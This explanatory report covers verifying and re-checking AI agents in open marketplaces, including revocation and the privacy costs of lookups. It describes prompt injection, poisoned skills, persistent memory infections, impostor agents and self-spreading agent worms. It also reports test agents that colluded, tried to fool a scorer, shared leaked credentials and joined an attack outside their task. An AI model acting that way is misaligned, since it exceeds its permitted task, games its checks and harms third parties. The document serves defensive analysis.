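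In the other, an agent for the South Korean company Hyundai Card managed a euro account at Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business. Hyundai Card signed a digital mandate that set out what its agent could do. When the agent asked to exchange currency, a second agent at Kinexys checked its identity and compared the request with the mandate. The second agent could carry out the trade, refer it to a person or refuse it. The companies have completed the first phase, which tested one agent dealing with another. Later phases will test one agent dealing with many others.

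Fraud filters flag signs of automation, such as a purchase from a cloud server at 3 a.m., which is normal for an honest agent. A recognised identity from one of these services could stop a bank from blocking such payments.

But the pilots are weak evidence about open systems. The companies already know each other, have accounts and contracts, and can go to court. Nobody in either pilot can pose as 1,000 unknown customers. Daly concludes that agents are still far from choosing suppliers, negotiating terms and completing purchases on their own, as the two agents in Lyon do.

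### Shell companies, self-hosted agents and people without documents

A principal can be a company, and one person can own many companies. Assuming registration costs $100 per company, the seller would have to spend about $100,000 to win the vote with 1,001 companies, which is a strong deterrent. But three companies would cost the translation company only $300, which it could easily recover if its reviewers approved enough bad work. A relying party can look for shared directors, addresses and bank accounts, or consult a register of companies' real owners where one exists. An owner who expects these checks can pay other people to appear as directors.

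Self-hosted agents are harder to bring into the system. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run an agent on it without a provider's permission. A marketplace or payment network can refuse agents that have no verified principal, but it can't stop them from sending messages or trading with each other elsewhere. An unverified agent can also pay a verified one to pass on its requests. The verified agent's principal is then responsible for what it passes on, but only if somebody can trace the harm to that agent.

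Binding also shuts out honest people who can't prove who they are. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification. A translator without identification could offer her agent's services through a company that acts as its principal, but the company would probably take a share of her income and could cut her off at any time.

A marketplace could offer another way to join, such as a bond or a phone check, but attackers can use it too. A false identity then costs only as much as the cheapest route the marketplace accepts. If the marketplace requires either a company registration or a British phone number, an attacker will pay 10 cents for a phone number instead of $100 for a registration. The marketplace can keep the cheaper route open if members who join that way can take small jobs but can't vote or review other agents' work.

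## Agents that change or are compromised after verification

Suppose every agent in the marketplace had a real, accountable principal. The translation company gets its credential on 1 October, after an issuer has examined its records, tested its agent and confirmed which software the agent runs. Everything in the credential is true that day, but the architects in Lyon need it to still be true seven weeks later, when they hire the agent on 20 November.

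Some claims stay true longer than others. A company rarely changes hands within seven weeks, but an agent's instructions and memory can change during a single conversation. A check describes the agent at the time it was checked, so the relying party has to guess how much has changed since.

### How a true claim becomes false

A thief can copy a private key without removing the original, so the company carries on as usual. The thief's signatures pass every check because they are made with the same key as the company's. Anyone who copied an access token from Moltbook's exposed database could likewise have acted as the agent it belonged to. Special hardware can hold a key without releasing it, which makes copying much harder, but an attacker who controls the agent can still get the hardware to sign things.

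Attackers can also take control of an agent through the text it reads, a technique called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence hidden in a document as if it were an instruction. Any file that a customer sends to the translation agent could contain such a sentence. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook that counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, including 60 identical posts from one account. For a time, anyone could also edit existing posts on Moltbook, so a post could become dangerous after somebody had vetted it.

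Many agents keep notes in ordinary text files, which they load at every start and can rewrite themselves. An injected instruction that gets into one of these files continues to affect the agent after the job ends, so it can do more damage than one the agent forgets. Attestation may not reveal the instruction, because the program and the model still match their published fingerprints. The fingerprint could cover the notes too, but it would then change whenever the agent edited them.

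Operators also extend their agents with skills, which are packages of instructions and code written by other people. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, has a public marketplace for them. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), this marketplace scans packages for malware but doesn't require anyone to review the code, and an installed skill runs with all of the agent's permissions. An agent can therefore pass verification and later install a harmful skill.

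A model update can change an agent's behaviour even if nobody attacks it, and can also change how easily others can attack it. In the AgentWorm experiments, the same attacks succeeded 40% of the time against agents running one model and 84% of the time against agents running another. An operator who swapped the first model for the second would roughly double the attacks' success rate without changing the agent's key, principal or written instructions. This is an inference, because the study compared models side by side and did not follow an agent through an update. A newer model may be safer, but the operator can't tell from the old test results whether the risk has risen or fallen.

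An identity can also change owners. On the ERC-8004 registries, each agent is a transferable token, and its ratings are attached to the agent's number rather than to its owner. Xiong and colleagues note that a transfer clears the wallet address where the agent receives payments, and the blockchain records the transfer publicly. A careful customer could therefore ignore ratings from before the last transfer. But an owner can avoid creating this record by selling the private key to the wallet that holds the token, or by selling the company that owns it.

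Sometimes only the operator's incentives change. Reid and colleagues use the term "last-mile betrayal" for an agent that builds up trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. Suppose the translation company makes a $20 profit on each of five jobs a week, or about $5,200 a year. If a customer then prepays $8,000 for a large contract, keeping the money without doing the work is worth more than 18 months of honest profit. The company's key, software and reviews are genuine, so a check made one minute before the payment would find nothing wrong.

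A well-known developer doesn't guarantee acceptable conduct either. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises that each was supposed to do alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible exercises, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. The developer and operator were known throughout, so a check of the principal claim would have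 passed. The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary commerce, because these were hacking tests and the main model involved was an internal one. The investigators also had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts.

### Replacement during a retry

An agent can also change in the middle of a job. Suppose the connection to the translation agent drops after page 30. If the architects' agent reconnects and sends the remaining ten pages without repeating the identity check, they may go to a different agent.

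Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, looked for this gap in 147 traces (step-by-step logs of agents at work). In 45 of them, agents repeated a failed request without verifying that the second attempt reached the same place as the first. Nobody had attacked these systems, so the traces show only that the check was missing. Some of the traces also come from setups with only one agent, where the retry went to a tool.

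Bappy and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with such a gap by building a team of ten agents that plan, research, write and review. They replaced one or more members with impostors and counted an attack as successful if later agents accepted the false output and passed it on. The attacks succeeded 76% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. The reviewing agents rarely corrected the result. With the best model, the team recovered after 22% of the successful substitutions.

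These percentages are best treated as rough. The paper reports 1,080 attack runs, but the design it describes (four attacks, three models, 20 tasks and three variants) gives 720. It also calls prompt injection the most effective attack, although it reports higher success rates for the other three. The researchers put the impostors in place themselves, so the experiment measures whether the other agents notice a replacement, not how easily an outsider could carry one out.

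To close this gap, the architects' agent can store the key from the first check and require a signature from that key on every reply, including after a reconnection. This takes a fraction of a millisecond per reply, but it doesn't help if the thief has the key.

### Compromise that spreads between agents

A compromise can also spread from one agent to another, because agents send each other text and a harmful instruction can include an order to pass it on.

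In 2024, researchers showed that a prompt can copy itself from one AI system to another. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with showing this for AI applications and Prompt Infection with showing it for models that message each other directly. Morris II targeted simple email assistants. According to Zhang, Wei and colleagues, the attack didn't take lasting control of an assistant and stopped once the poisoned text was no longer in the material the assistant was reading.

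Their own experiment used an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations. On an isolated network, an infected agent tried to infect another by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a poisoned skill or sending the harmful instructions directly. The researchers combined these three routes with three kinds of harmful instruction and five models, and ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. An attack counted as a success only if the target stored the instructions permanently, carried them out after a restart and then passed them on.

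Overall, 63% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers also measured how far an infection travelled along a chain of agents, up to a limit of five steps:

| Route | Successful attacks | Average steps along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Poisoned skill | 82% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 |

Direct messages travelled less far because each agent reworded the instructions slightly, making them vaguer and less convincing, while a web page or a skill stays the same however many agents pass it on. The chain tests appear to have used the most vulnerable of the five models, so other agents might break the chain sooner. The researchers also installed the skill packages in advance, so the 82% figure may be too high for an attacker who has to get them installed.

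Persistence is the most important result for re-checking. In all 90 trials that tested it, the instructions were still in place after five restarts, so an infected agent doesn't recover on its own. Some agents refused to carry out the harmful instruction but still passed it on, so a verifier that looks only for harmful actions would clear them.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied a subtler kind of spread, in which one agent persuades another to adopt an idea and pass it on. They used a language model to write and improve messages over several rounds, keeping the ones that spread best. In one setting, six agents shared a programming project, and one started out carrying the idea. A message promoting AI dominance over humans spread among agents running some models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude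 Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, like a devotion to whales, spread more widely.

In the other setting, agents met in pairs, exchanged a few messages and then kept only what they had written in their files. The infectious messages here told agents to do something, from writing an advertisement into a file to deleting a user's files. An infected agent infected its partner 55% of the time if it had stored the message in the file it loads at every start, but only 17% of the time if it had stored the message elsewhere, mostly because it then never brought the subject up.

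An infection grows when each infected agent passes it to more than one other agent on average. If the chance of infection per meeting is p, each infected agent must have more than 1/p meetings on average, so two are enough when p is 55%.

However, Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that these infections are fragile. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped them almost completely, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected agents to remove the message. Agents with a task to do often got distracted and did not pass the message on. In a simulated social network similar to Moltbook, the messages failed to spread through posts. The one moderate success needed an ordinary malicious program to do part of the copying. In records from the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one.

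Warnings were much less effective against AgentWorm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, reports that even the most specific warning only cut the success rate from 65% to 37%. Running agents in temporary, isolated environments, where they couldn't change their permanent files, cut the rate to zero in the tests. The two studies used different models and different messages, so it isn't clear why warnings worked so much better in one of them. Together they suggest that compromise could spread among agents that can rewrite their own instructions, but neither shows that this has happened on a large scale outside a laboratory.

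### How many compromised agents go unnoticed

Suppose each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised at a given moment. A relying party that deals with one agent has little to worry about. But the chance that 1,000 agents are all uncompromised is

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37

or 37%. With 10,000 agents it falls to about 1 in 22,000. A large open system almost always contains some compromised agents, so the useful questions are how many there are and how long they stay.

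A verifier can catch agents that become compromised after verification by checking them again. Suppose there are N agents, and each has a probability λ of becoming compromised on a given day. The verifier re-checks every agent once every T days, and we assume for now that each check is perfect and leads to immediate repair.

Attackers compromise about Nλ agents a day. A compromise is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so it lasts T/2 days on average before the verifier finds it. Multiplying the two gives the number of agents that are compromised and undetected at any time:

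NλT/2

This is accurate when λT is small. With 100,000 agents and a daily risk of 0.0001, attackers compromise ten agents a day, and each agent has about a 3.6% chance of becoming compromised within a year. These rates are assumed, since nobody has measured them for open agent systems.

| Re-check interval | Checks per day | Compromised and undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3,333 | 150 |
| 10 days | 10,000 | 50 |
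| 1 day | 100,000 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 2.4 million | 0.2 |

Checking agents daily instead of monthly cuts the number of undetected agents from 150 to 5 but requires thirty times as many checks. At one cent per check, the daily cost rises from about $33 to $1,000, which a marketplace of this size might well accept.

Growth makes this harder in one respect. If the re-check interval stays the same, a system with ten times as many agents needs ten times as many checks, and the compromised share of agents doesn't change. That is enough if each compromised agent harms only its own customers. But sometimes a single compromised agent can harm everyone, for example by leaking a document that hundreds of agents share. The verifier then wants to hold the total number at some level K, and solving K = NλT/2 for T gives the number of checks this takes each day:

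N/T = N<sup>2</sup>λ/(2K)

To keep the number of undetected agents constant, the number of daily checks must grow with the square of the number of agents. Keeping it at 5 takes 100,000 checks a day with 100,000 agents, and 10 million a day with a million agents.

More frequent checks also don't stop attackers from compromising ten agents a day. They only shorten the time an attacker controls each one. If an attacker needs one hour to copy a customer's documents, daily checks catch about one in 24 compromises before the copying is finished, and monthly checks catch about one in 720.

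### Checks that miss things

Real checks aren't perfect. Suppose each one detects a compromise with probability q, independently of the others. The verifier needs 1/q checks on average, and the first comes after T/2 days, so the average time to detection is

T(1/q − 1/2)

With perfect checks this is T/2, as before. If each check finds only half of the compromises, it is 1.5T, three times as long. Monthly checks then leave 450 compromised agents undetected and daily checks leave 15. The verifier can make up for a poor check by repeating it more often, if each attempt has an independent chance of success.

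Checks often can't detect every kind of compromise. A signature check never reveals a stolen key, however often the verifier repeats it, and attestation that covers only the program never reveals a bad instruction in the agent's notes. If 10% of compromises are of a kind that the check can't detect, the number of undetected compromised agents grows by one every day. After a year there are about 365 of them, compared with five if daily checks could catch every compromise. Only a different kind of check, or an event such as a customer's complaint, would expose them. Infections that change their wording as they spread make this worse, because a search for a known text misses the new versions.

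More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one healthy agent in 1,000, monthly checks produce about three false alarms a day alongside the ten real cases. Daily checks produce about 100, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Somebody has to investigate the alarms, or the marketplace has to suspend about 100 healthy agents every day.

The formula also gives only an average, which can hide large batches. If an attacker poisons a popular skill, all the agents that use it are compromised at once. An average of ten a day could mean 10,000 agents on one day and none for nearly three years. A verifier staffed for ten cases a day would not be ready for 10,000 at once.

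### What changes when compromise spreads

Spread changes the calculation more than missed detections do, because the number of new compromises then depends on how long the old ones last. Suppose each compromised agent takes over b others per day. Before the verifier finds it, it takes over bT/2 others on average. If this number is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and the total settles at

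(NλT/2) / (1 − bT/2)

If each compromised agent takes over another one every ten days, b is 0.1. Daily checks then leave 5.3 compromised agents undetected, compared with 5 without spread, and checks every ten days leave 100 instead of 50. At intervals above 20 days, bT/2 exceeds 1, and the number of compromised agents keeps growing until few vulnerable ones are left. Monthly checks would leave 150 agents compromised without spread, but with it they could leave a large part of the system compromised.

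Zhang, Wei and colleagues made a similar projection from their measured success rates. They assumed 40,000 agents that each meet five others per cycle. Operators clean a fixed share of the infected agents each cycle, and cleaned agents can be reinfected. Even if operators clean half of the infected agents every cycle, 37% to 58% of all agents remain infected in the long run, depending on the model.

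They conclude that cleaning alone can't prevent a large outbreak, although in their equations it can, but only if operators clean more than about 67% of infected agents per cycle for the most resistant model and 81% for the most vulnerable. If a cycle lasts an hour, a verifier that doesn't know which agents are infected would have to check at least 67,000 out of every 100,000 agents each hour.

The projection is probably too pessimistic for real networks. It assumes that agents meet at random and all run the same model, and that the attack works equally well at every step. Real agents tend to deal with the same partners repeatedly, which slows an infection. Operators who clean an agent would probably try to fix the vulnerability that let the infection in, leaving fewer and fewer agents to infect. Still, the threshold doesn't depend on these details. Software can send messages faster than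 people can organise checks, so an interval between checks that is short enough against ordinary theft may be too long against an attack that spreads.

### Why revocation arrives late

Once a problem is found, somebody has to withdraw the agent's credential or authority, and everyone who relies on it has to learn of the withdrawal before they act.

Reid and colleagues describe a case that shows how a revocation can be delayed. During a negotiation, a principal halved its procurement agent's spending limit and correctly entered the new limit in the company's own access system. The revocation was delayed because the agent never checked the system for the current limit before closing the deal.

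In a 72-hour negotiation, an agent that checks its limit every six hours makes 12 checks and may still act on a limit that is almost six hours old. If it instead checks once, immediately before it commits to the purchase, the limit is at most a few seconds old. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of confirmation and a cooling-off period during which the principal can cancel.

When a check can detect a change, its timing can matter more than its frequency. The architects' agent should look up the seller's credential just before it sends the tender document, because it can't take the document back. The number of checks then grows with the number of risky actions, and may be much smaller than if every agent were checked every hour. But a last-minute lookup doesn't help if nobody has discovered the problem yet. DigiNotar revoked the false certificate for Google's websites 50 days after an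 intruder created it, and until then a lookup would have found nothing wrong.

Delegation adds further delay. Suppose the procurement agent passes part of its budget to a helper, which passes part of that to a second helper. The procurement agent updates its information from the company's system once an hour, and each helper updates from the agent above it equally often. If the company lowers the spending limit, the change can take up to three hours to reach the last helper. The added delay disappears if every helper checks with the company's system directly, but that system then has to handle requests from agents it may have no record of.

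The relying party also needs a rule for when the lookup fails. If the issuer's server doesn't respond, the architects' agent can refuse to deal, but then it turns away honest sellers whenever the server is down. It can instead go ahead with the information it has, but then an attacker with a revoked credential only has to block the connection to the server to be accepted. Going ahead may be reasonable for a $60 job, but waiting is safer for a confidential document.

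## Continuous verification and surveillance

The best time for the architects in Lyon to look up the seller's credential is just before they send the tender document, because a check tied to each deal catches more revocations in time than an hourly one. But whoever answers the lookup learns that the two parties are about to do business, and the lookup leaves a record of the deal. An issuer that re-checks an agent every hour learns nothing about the agent's customers, because the check happens whether or not the agent has any.

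### What the issuer learns from each lookup

If the translation agent has 200 interactions a day and each relying party asks the issuer whether the agent's credential is still valid, the issuer receives 73,000 requests a year about this one agent. It can see the network address and time of each request, so it can work out who the company's customers are, how often they return and when business is slow. An issuer that serves 10,000 such agents could collect 730 million of these records a year.

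Relying parties also reveal information about themselves when they verify other agents. If a company's agent looks up two merger lawyers, a valuation firm and a bank in one afternoon, the issuer can guess that the company is planning a takeover. An agent that checks 50 sellers before asking for quotes reveals what its principal wants to buy.

Monitoring an agent's behaviour reveals much more than this. To judge whether the translation is faithful, a monitor has to read the translation and the confidential tender document. The agent's logs may also contain its instructions and notes, including the lowest price its principal would accept. Anyone who breaks into the monitor's systems gets all of this for every agent it watches.

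### How browsers reported what people were reading

Web browsers made lookups like these for years. A website's certificate can be revoked before it expires, so a browser needs a way to check. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends the certificate's serial number to the authority that issued it. The authority's server replies with a signed status of good, revoked or unknown. The serial number identifies the website and the network address points to the visitor, so the authority could record who visits which site.

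Let's Encrypt ended its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that the service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its busiest, earlier that year. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of which users visited which sites. It ended the service mainly because it might retain this data by accident or be legally compelled to collect it. Aas also says that the service used considerable resources every year. Akamai donated a network of servers that answered most of the requests, but about 15,000 a second still reached Let's Encrypt's own machines.

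The shutdown took more than a year to arrange. An industry body had made OCSP optional for certificate authorities in August 2023, but Microsoft still required it, according to Let's Encrypt's *Intent to End OCSP Service*. Let's Encrypt stopped putting the service's address in new certificates on 7 May 2025. Its certificates lasted 90 days, so those containing the address had all expired by the time the service closed.

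Despite the number of requests, the security benefit was limited. Most OCSP software "fails open", as Let's Encrypt notes, meaning it carries on if no answer arrives. People were therefore revealing their browsing for a check that an attacker could bypass by blocking the query.

### Letting the website carry the answer

Browsers and servers already had a way to avoid exposing visitors, called stapling. The website regularly requests its own certificate's status from the authority and passes the signed, dated answer on to every visitor. The browser checks the signature and date, so it doesn't need to contact the authority. The authority learns only that the website is still running.

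A dishonest website can leave the answer out, so certificates could include an instruction, called Must-Staple, for browsers to refuse the connection if no answer came with the certificate. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* explains that Must-Staple never gained wide browser support, and that popular web servers implemented stapling in ways that risked taking sites offline.

Some website operators objected to losing OCSP support. In *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, an operator who had correctly set up stapling argued that other people's mistakes were no reason to remove it, and that Let's Encrypt wasn't collecting the data anyway. The first argument is stronger, since a site that stapled its answers was already protecting its visitors, while the second overlooks Let's Encrypt's worry about what it might be forced to collect later.

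An agent market could revive stapling more easily than the web could, because it doesn't have decades of old software to support. The architects' agent could demand an answer no more than ten minutes old before it sends the tender document. If the seller's agent fetches a new answer every ten minutes, the issuer gets 52,560 requests a year, which don't reveal who the customers are or when deals happen. If the agent fetches an answer only when a customer appears, the issuer can still see when the company is doing business.

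### Downloading the whole list

Let's Encrypt now publishes revocation information only as lists. A relying party downloads the list of revoked certificates and checks a certificate against it locally, so the issuer can't tell which certificate the party checked.

Lists can be large, which was another objection in the *Plea*. A compact format could use one bit per agent credential, set to 1 if the issuer has revoked it, so a list for ten million agents would take up 1.25 megabytes. If 100,000 relying parties downloaded it every hour, the issuer would send about 125 gigabytes an hour, which is affordable. The W3C's format for verifiable credentials works this way and requires at least 131,072 entries per list. Downloading the smallest permitted list reveals only that the downloader is interested in one of those 131,072 credentials.

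People who want to prevent tracking disagree about whether even downloading a status list is acceptable. In an email quoted by Blockchain Commons, Manu Sporny, who works on W3C credential standards, argued that it reveals far less than asking an issuer about one person. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* takes the stricter view that any direct contact between the relying party and the issuer, even to check for revocation, creates a risk.

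Sporny is right if the issuer is honest, but a dishonest issuer could give every credential its own list address, so that each download would identify the agent. Relying parties can prevent this by getting lists from a shared copy maintained by a third party, much as browser makers distribute revocation data to their users. The third party has to keep the copy up to date and must not tamper with it, although the issuer's signature on each list makes tampering easy to detect.

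### Driving licences that phone home

The dispute over "phoning home" began with driving licences on mobile phones. The international standard for them, ISO/IEC 18013-5, dates from 2021 and allows two ways to deliver the data. AAMVA's *mDL Implementation Guidelines*, from the association of North American motor vehicle agencies, describe both:

- In *device retrieval*, the phone sends signed licence data straight to the reader. The reader checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it can download in advance.
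- In *server retrieval*, the phone gives the reader a token. The reader sends the token to the issuer's server, which returns the licence data.

The standard requires device retrieval and makes server retrieval optional. Server retrieval could let an issuer see when someone used a licence, what data they shared and possibly their network address, as AAMVA's Ryan Williams explained in a webinar covered in Biometric Update's *Server retrieval*.

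On 2 June 2025, more than 80 organisations and experts launched a campaign called No Phone Home. Commsrisk's *Experts and NGOs Back 'No Phone Home' Campaign Against Digital ID* reproduces the opening of their statement, in which they ask for identity systems that authorities have no technical ability to use for tracking. They predict that if the ability exists, even if it is inactive, someone will eventually use it. The ACLU's *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm* (2025) adds that if every use of a licence has to go through the government, an abusive government can also block a person from using it.

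The campaign's strongest argument is that software stays in use for decades, so it can outlast the policy behind a promise not to track people. The Decentralized Identity Foundation points out that programmers often build the entire standard into shared code, so a government that bans tracking today could switch it on in an emergency.

Christopher Goh, who works on digital identity for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, defends the standard in Biometric Update's *ISO's mDL standard can't guarantee issuer trustworthiness*. He argues that credit card payments and government logins already use server retrieval, and that organisations would build it for licences with or without a standard. The standards committee included it as an option so that those who used it would at least do so securely. He thinks the law should deal with untrustworthy issuers.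 Andrew Hughes, who is also on the committee, added in the webinar that an issuer would have to spend money to enable server retrieval and couldn't do so by accident.

The industry also complained about how campaigners described the technology. The Identity and Access Forum's *Statement from the Identity & Access Forum Steering Committee on mDL Privacy* (2025) opposed all surveillance but said others had misrepresented the standard. Looker (2025), who supported the campaign's message, made a similar complaint on a W3C mailing list.

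The ACLU wrote that digital licences were being built to notify the government at every use, but device retrieval doesn't do this. For example, Biometric Update's *US states deepen mobile ID rollouts* cites the Illinois Secretary of State as saying that neither the state nor Apple knows when or where people show the licences in their Apple wallets. But correcting the ACLU's claim doesn't answer the argument about future governments, for whom the cost of enabling server retrieval would be a small obstacle.

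The campaign has won most of what it wanted in the United States. Engadget's *The safety and privacy concerns of storing your driver's license* reports that AAMVA prohibited server retrieval in 2025 and kept the ban in its July 2026 guidelines. A Utah law that took effect in May 2026 forbids any mechanism that lets the state track when people present its digital IDs. Utah's chief privacy officer has asked other states to adopt similar rules by January 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Utah pushes SEDI privacy framework as alternative to digital ID tracking*. Goh reported strong support for removing server retrieval from the standard itself, but the revised version was still a draft in March 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

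The argument about tracking also applies to agents, because the records describe the dealings of the people and companies behind them. The argument about blocking applies less well, because a person whose licence stops working may be unable to travel, while a principal whose agent stops working usually loses money. If somebody has hijacked the agent, the principal will want the issuer to block it as fast as possible.

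### Short-lived credentials

An issuer can also avoid most lookups by signing short-lived credentials. If the translation agent renews its credential every day, the issuer handles 365 renewals a year instead of 73,000 lookups, and customers never contact it. To revoke the credential, the issuer declines to renew it. This method fails safely, because an attacker who blocks the connection only prevents the agent from renewing its credential.

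The weakness is that a thief who steals the agent's key can use it until the current credential expires, which is up to a day after the company reports the theft, and half a day on average if the report comes at a random time. An issuer whose servers go down for longer than a day also leaves all its honest customers without valid credentials. Mobile driver's licences use a similar arrangement with a longer interval, and Californians have to refresh their mobile IDs every 30 days, according to LAist's *More than half of California drivers can now use a mobile ID* (2026).

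All the designs so far hide the relying party from the issuer, but they don't hide the agent from the relying party. If the translation agent shows the same credential to 50 customers, they can pool their records and work out its client list. Anonymous credentials prevent this by having the agent show a zero-knowledge proof instead of the credential. The proof establishes that the agent holds a credential from a certain issuer and that certain statements in it are true, for example that its principal is a registered French company. Each proof looks different, so the relying parties can't link them, even with the issuer's help.

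An anonymous credential still has to be current. The agent can prove that its credential hasn't expired, or download the latest revocation list and prove that its entry isn't marked. Goh likewise notes that zero-knowledge proofs might replace server retrieval for licences but would still depend on how fresh the data on the phone is.

| Design | What the issuer learns | What the relying party learns about the agent | How old the answer can be |
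|---|---|---|---|
| Live query | Who asked about which agent, and when | Its identifier | Seconds, unless the issuer reuses old answers |
| Stapled answer | When the agent fetched an answer | Its identifier | Up to the relying party's limit, such as ten minutes |
| Downloaded list | Who downloaded which list, and when | Its identifier | Time since the list was made, such as an hour |
| Short-lived credential | When the agent renewed it | Its identifier | Up to the credential's lifetime, such as a day |
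| Anonymous credential | When the agent renewed it or fetched a list | Only what it chooses to prove | Same as the list or expiry date used in the proof |

For most agent deals, a stapled answer looks like the best compromise, because it can be almost as fresh as the answer to a live query and reveals very little to the issuer. Anonymous credentials protect the agent's privacy better, but they require more computation and make misbehaviour harder to punish.

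### Enforcing a limit without knowing names

The per-service pseudonyms used for proof of personhood let a service tell whether an anonymous visitor has already used its free trial. The principal's software holds a secret number that an issuer has signed without seeing it. The software always derives the same tag from that secret and the service's name, so the service can refuse a second account.

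The same method can enforce a rate limit. Suppose a dictionary website gives each principal 100 free searches a day:

1. For each search, the agent makes a new tag from the secret, the website's name, today's date and a counter. Nobody can work backwards from the tag to the secret.
2. The agent sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed the secret and that the counter is between 1 and 100. The proof reveals neither number.
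3. The website rejects any tag it has already seen that day. After 100 searches the agent has no unused tags left until midnight.

Each website gets different tags, so two websites can't tell that they have the same visitor. If the agent searches without logging in, even its searches on the same day look unrelated. The website has to store the day's tags, but if 100,000 principals use all their searches, that is only ten million tags, or about 320 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

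The limit applies to principals rather than agents, so the translation company can run 200 agents with the same secret and they share one allowance. But a company that obtains ten signed secrets from careless issuers gets 1,000 searches a day.

A stricter version exposes anyone who exceeds the limit. Let s be the secret and let a be another number that the software derives from the secret, the date and the counter. The website sends a random number x with each request, and the agent has to reply with

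y = s + ax

and a proof that it calculated y correctly. One reply reveals nothing about s, because for any possible secret there is some value of a that fits. If the agent uses the same counter value twice, s and a stay the same but x changes. Suppose s is 17 and a is 5. When x is 3 the agent replies 32, and when x is 4 it replies 37. Anyone who sees both replies can work out that a is 5 and therefore that s is 32 − 15 = 17. Real systems do this with remainders and enormous numbers, but the algebra is the same.

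Anyone who learns the secret can recompute the principal's tags on every website. If the issuer kept a fingerprint of the secret when signing it, the issuer can also link those tags to the principal's name. An agent could incur this harsh penalty by mistake, for example if it crashes, restarts from yesterday's backup and reuses a counter value.

Ordinary information can also identify an anonymous agent. Suppose 100,000 agents hold credentials from one issuer, and an agent proves that it offers translation (true of one in 100), that its principal is French (one in 20) and that it joined this month (one in 25). If these facts are independent, only about two agents fit the description. A card payment, a network address or a distinctive writing style can also identify an agent.

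### What becomes harder when nobody can link an agent's actions

Unlinkable pseudonyms also protect dishonest agents. Suppose the translation company takes an $8,000 prepayment on one marketplace and disappears. The marketplace bans its pseudonym, but the company uses a different one on each marketplace. If it can do this on 50 of them, it collects $400,000. If it had used the same name everywhere, it would probably have been caught after the first few.

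Shared reputation has the same difficulty. The architects want to know how the agent behaved elsewhere, but records of that behavior also reveal who its customers are. Utah's lawmakers treat this kind of connection as a threat. *S.B. 275*, the bill that became the state's digital identity law, defines "cross-context correlation" as the ability to infer that separate presentations of an identity relate to the same person, an ability that a shared reputation system requires.

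Some proposals deliberately make agents' actions linkable. Ramil and colleagues want each agent to have a "behavioural fingerprint", a set of performance measurements over time. If the measurements suddenly change, others can suspect that the operator has swapped the model, even if an issuer still vouches for the old one. A one-time check would miss such a swap. But somebody has to keep observing the agent, and the design aims to recognise the same agent across platforms that don't trust each other.

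One cryptographic compromise is to include the principal's name in each proof in encrypted form and give a tracing authority the key. The architects could then sue a seller that leaked their document, and honest sellers would stay anonymous to everyone except the authority. However, the authority could unmask anyone, which is the kind of hidden capability that No Phone Home opposes. Splitting the key among five organisations, so that at least three must cooperate to use it, reduces the danger. If each independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that three or more are compromised is about 1 in 100,000. This estimate is unreliable if all five are in the same country, because one law could compel them all.

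Another compromise is to ban agents without identifying them. Marketplaces publish the tags of banned agents, and every newcomer proves that its secret didn't produce any of them. The cheating translation company couldn't give this proof, so a ban on one marketplace would apply on all 50. In simple versions, the work of each proof grows with the length of the list. If each entry takes a millisecond, a list of 10,000 adds ten seconds to every proof. Someone also has to decide which bans are fair, and an agent wrongly banned by one marketplace loses access to all of them. The architects still can't sue, because nobody learns who the company is.

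No arrangement offers both complete anonymity and full accountability. A sensible compromise is to let agents stay anonymous for small, reversible dealings, such as dictionary searches, and to require a traceable principal when a counterparty could lose a lot.

### The case for watching agents

Many researchers think that society currently knows too little about what agents do. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, call for more "visibility", which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They examine three ways to get it:

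- *Agent identifiers* show that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one.
- *Real-time monitoring* analyses activity as it happens, so that someone can step in.
- *Activity logs* keep a record for later investigation.

Chan and colleagues' best argument for monitoring is that some harm can't be seen in advance or in any single case. Tests before release don't cover how users will later modify an agent, give it tools or connect it to other services. They give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and makes the final decision. If it is slightly biased, no rejected applicant can tell, and the pattern may appear only when someone compares hiring decisions across many companies. Agents can also start other agents, which may keep running after the first is stopped, and without records an investigator may never find them.

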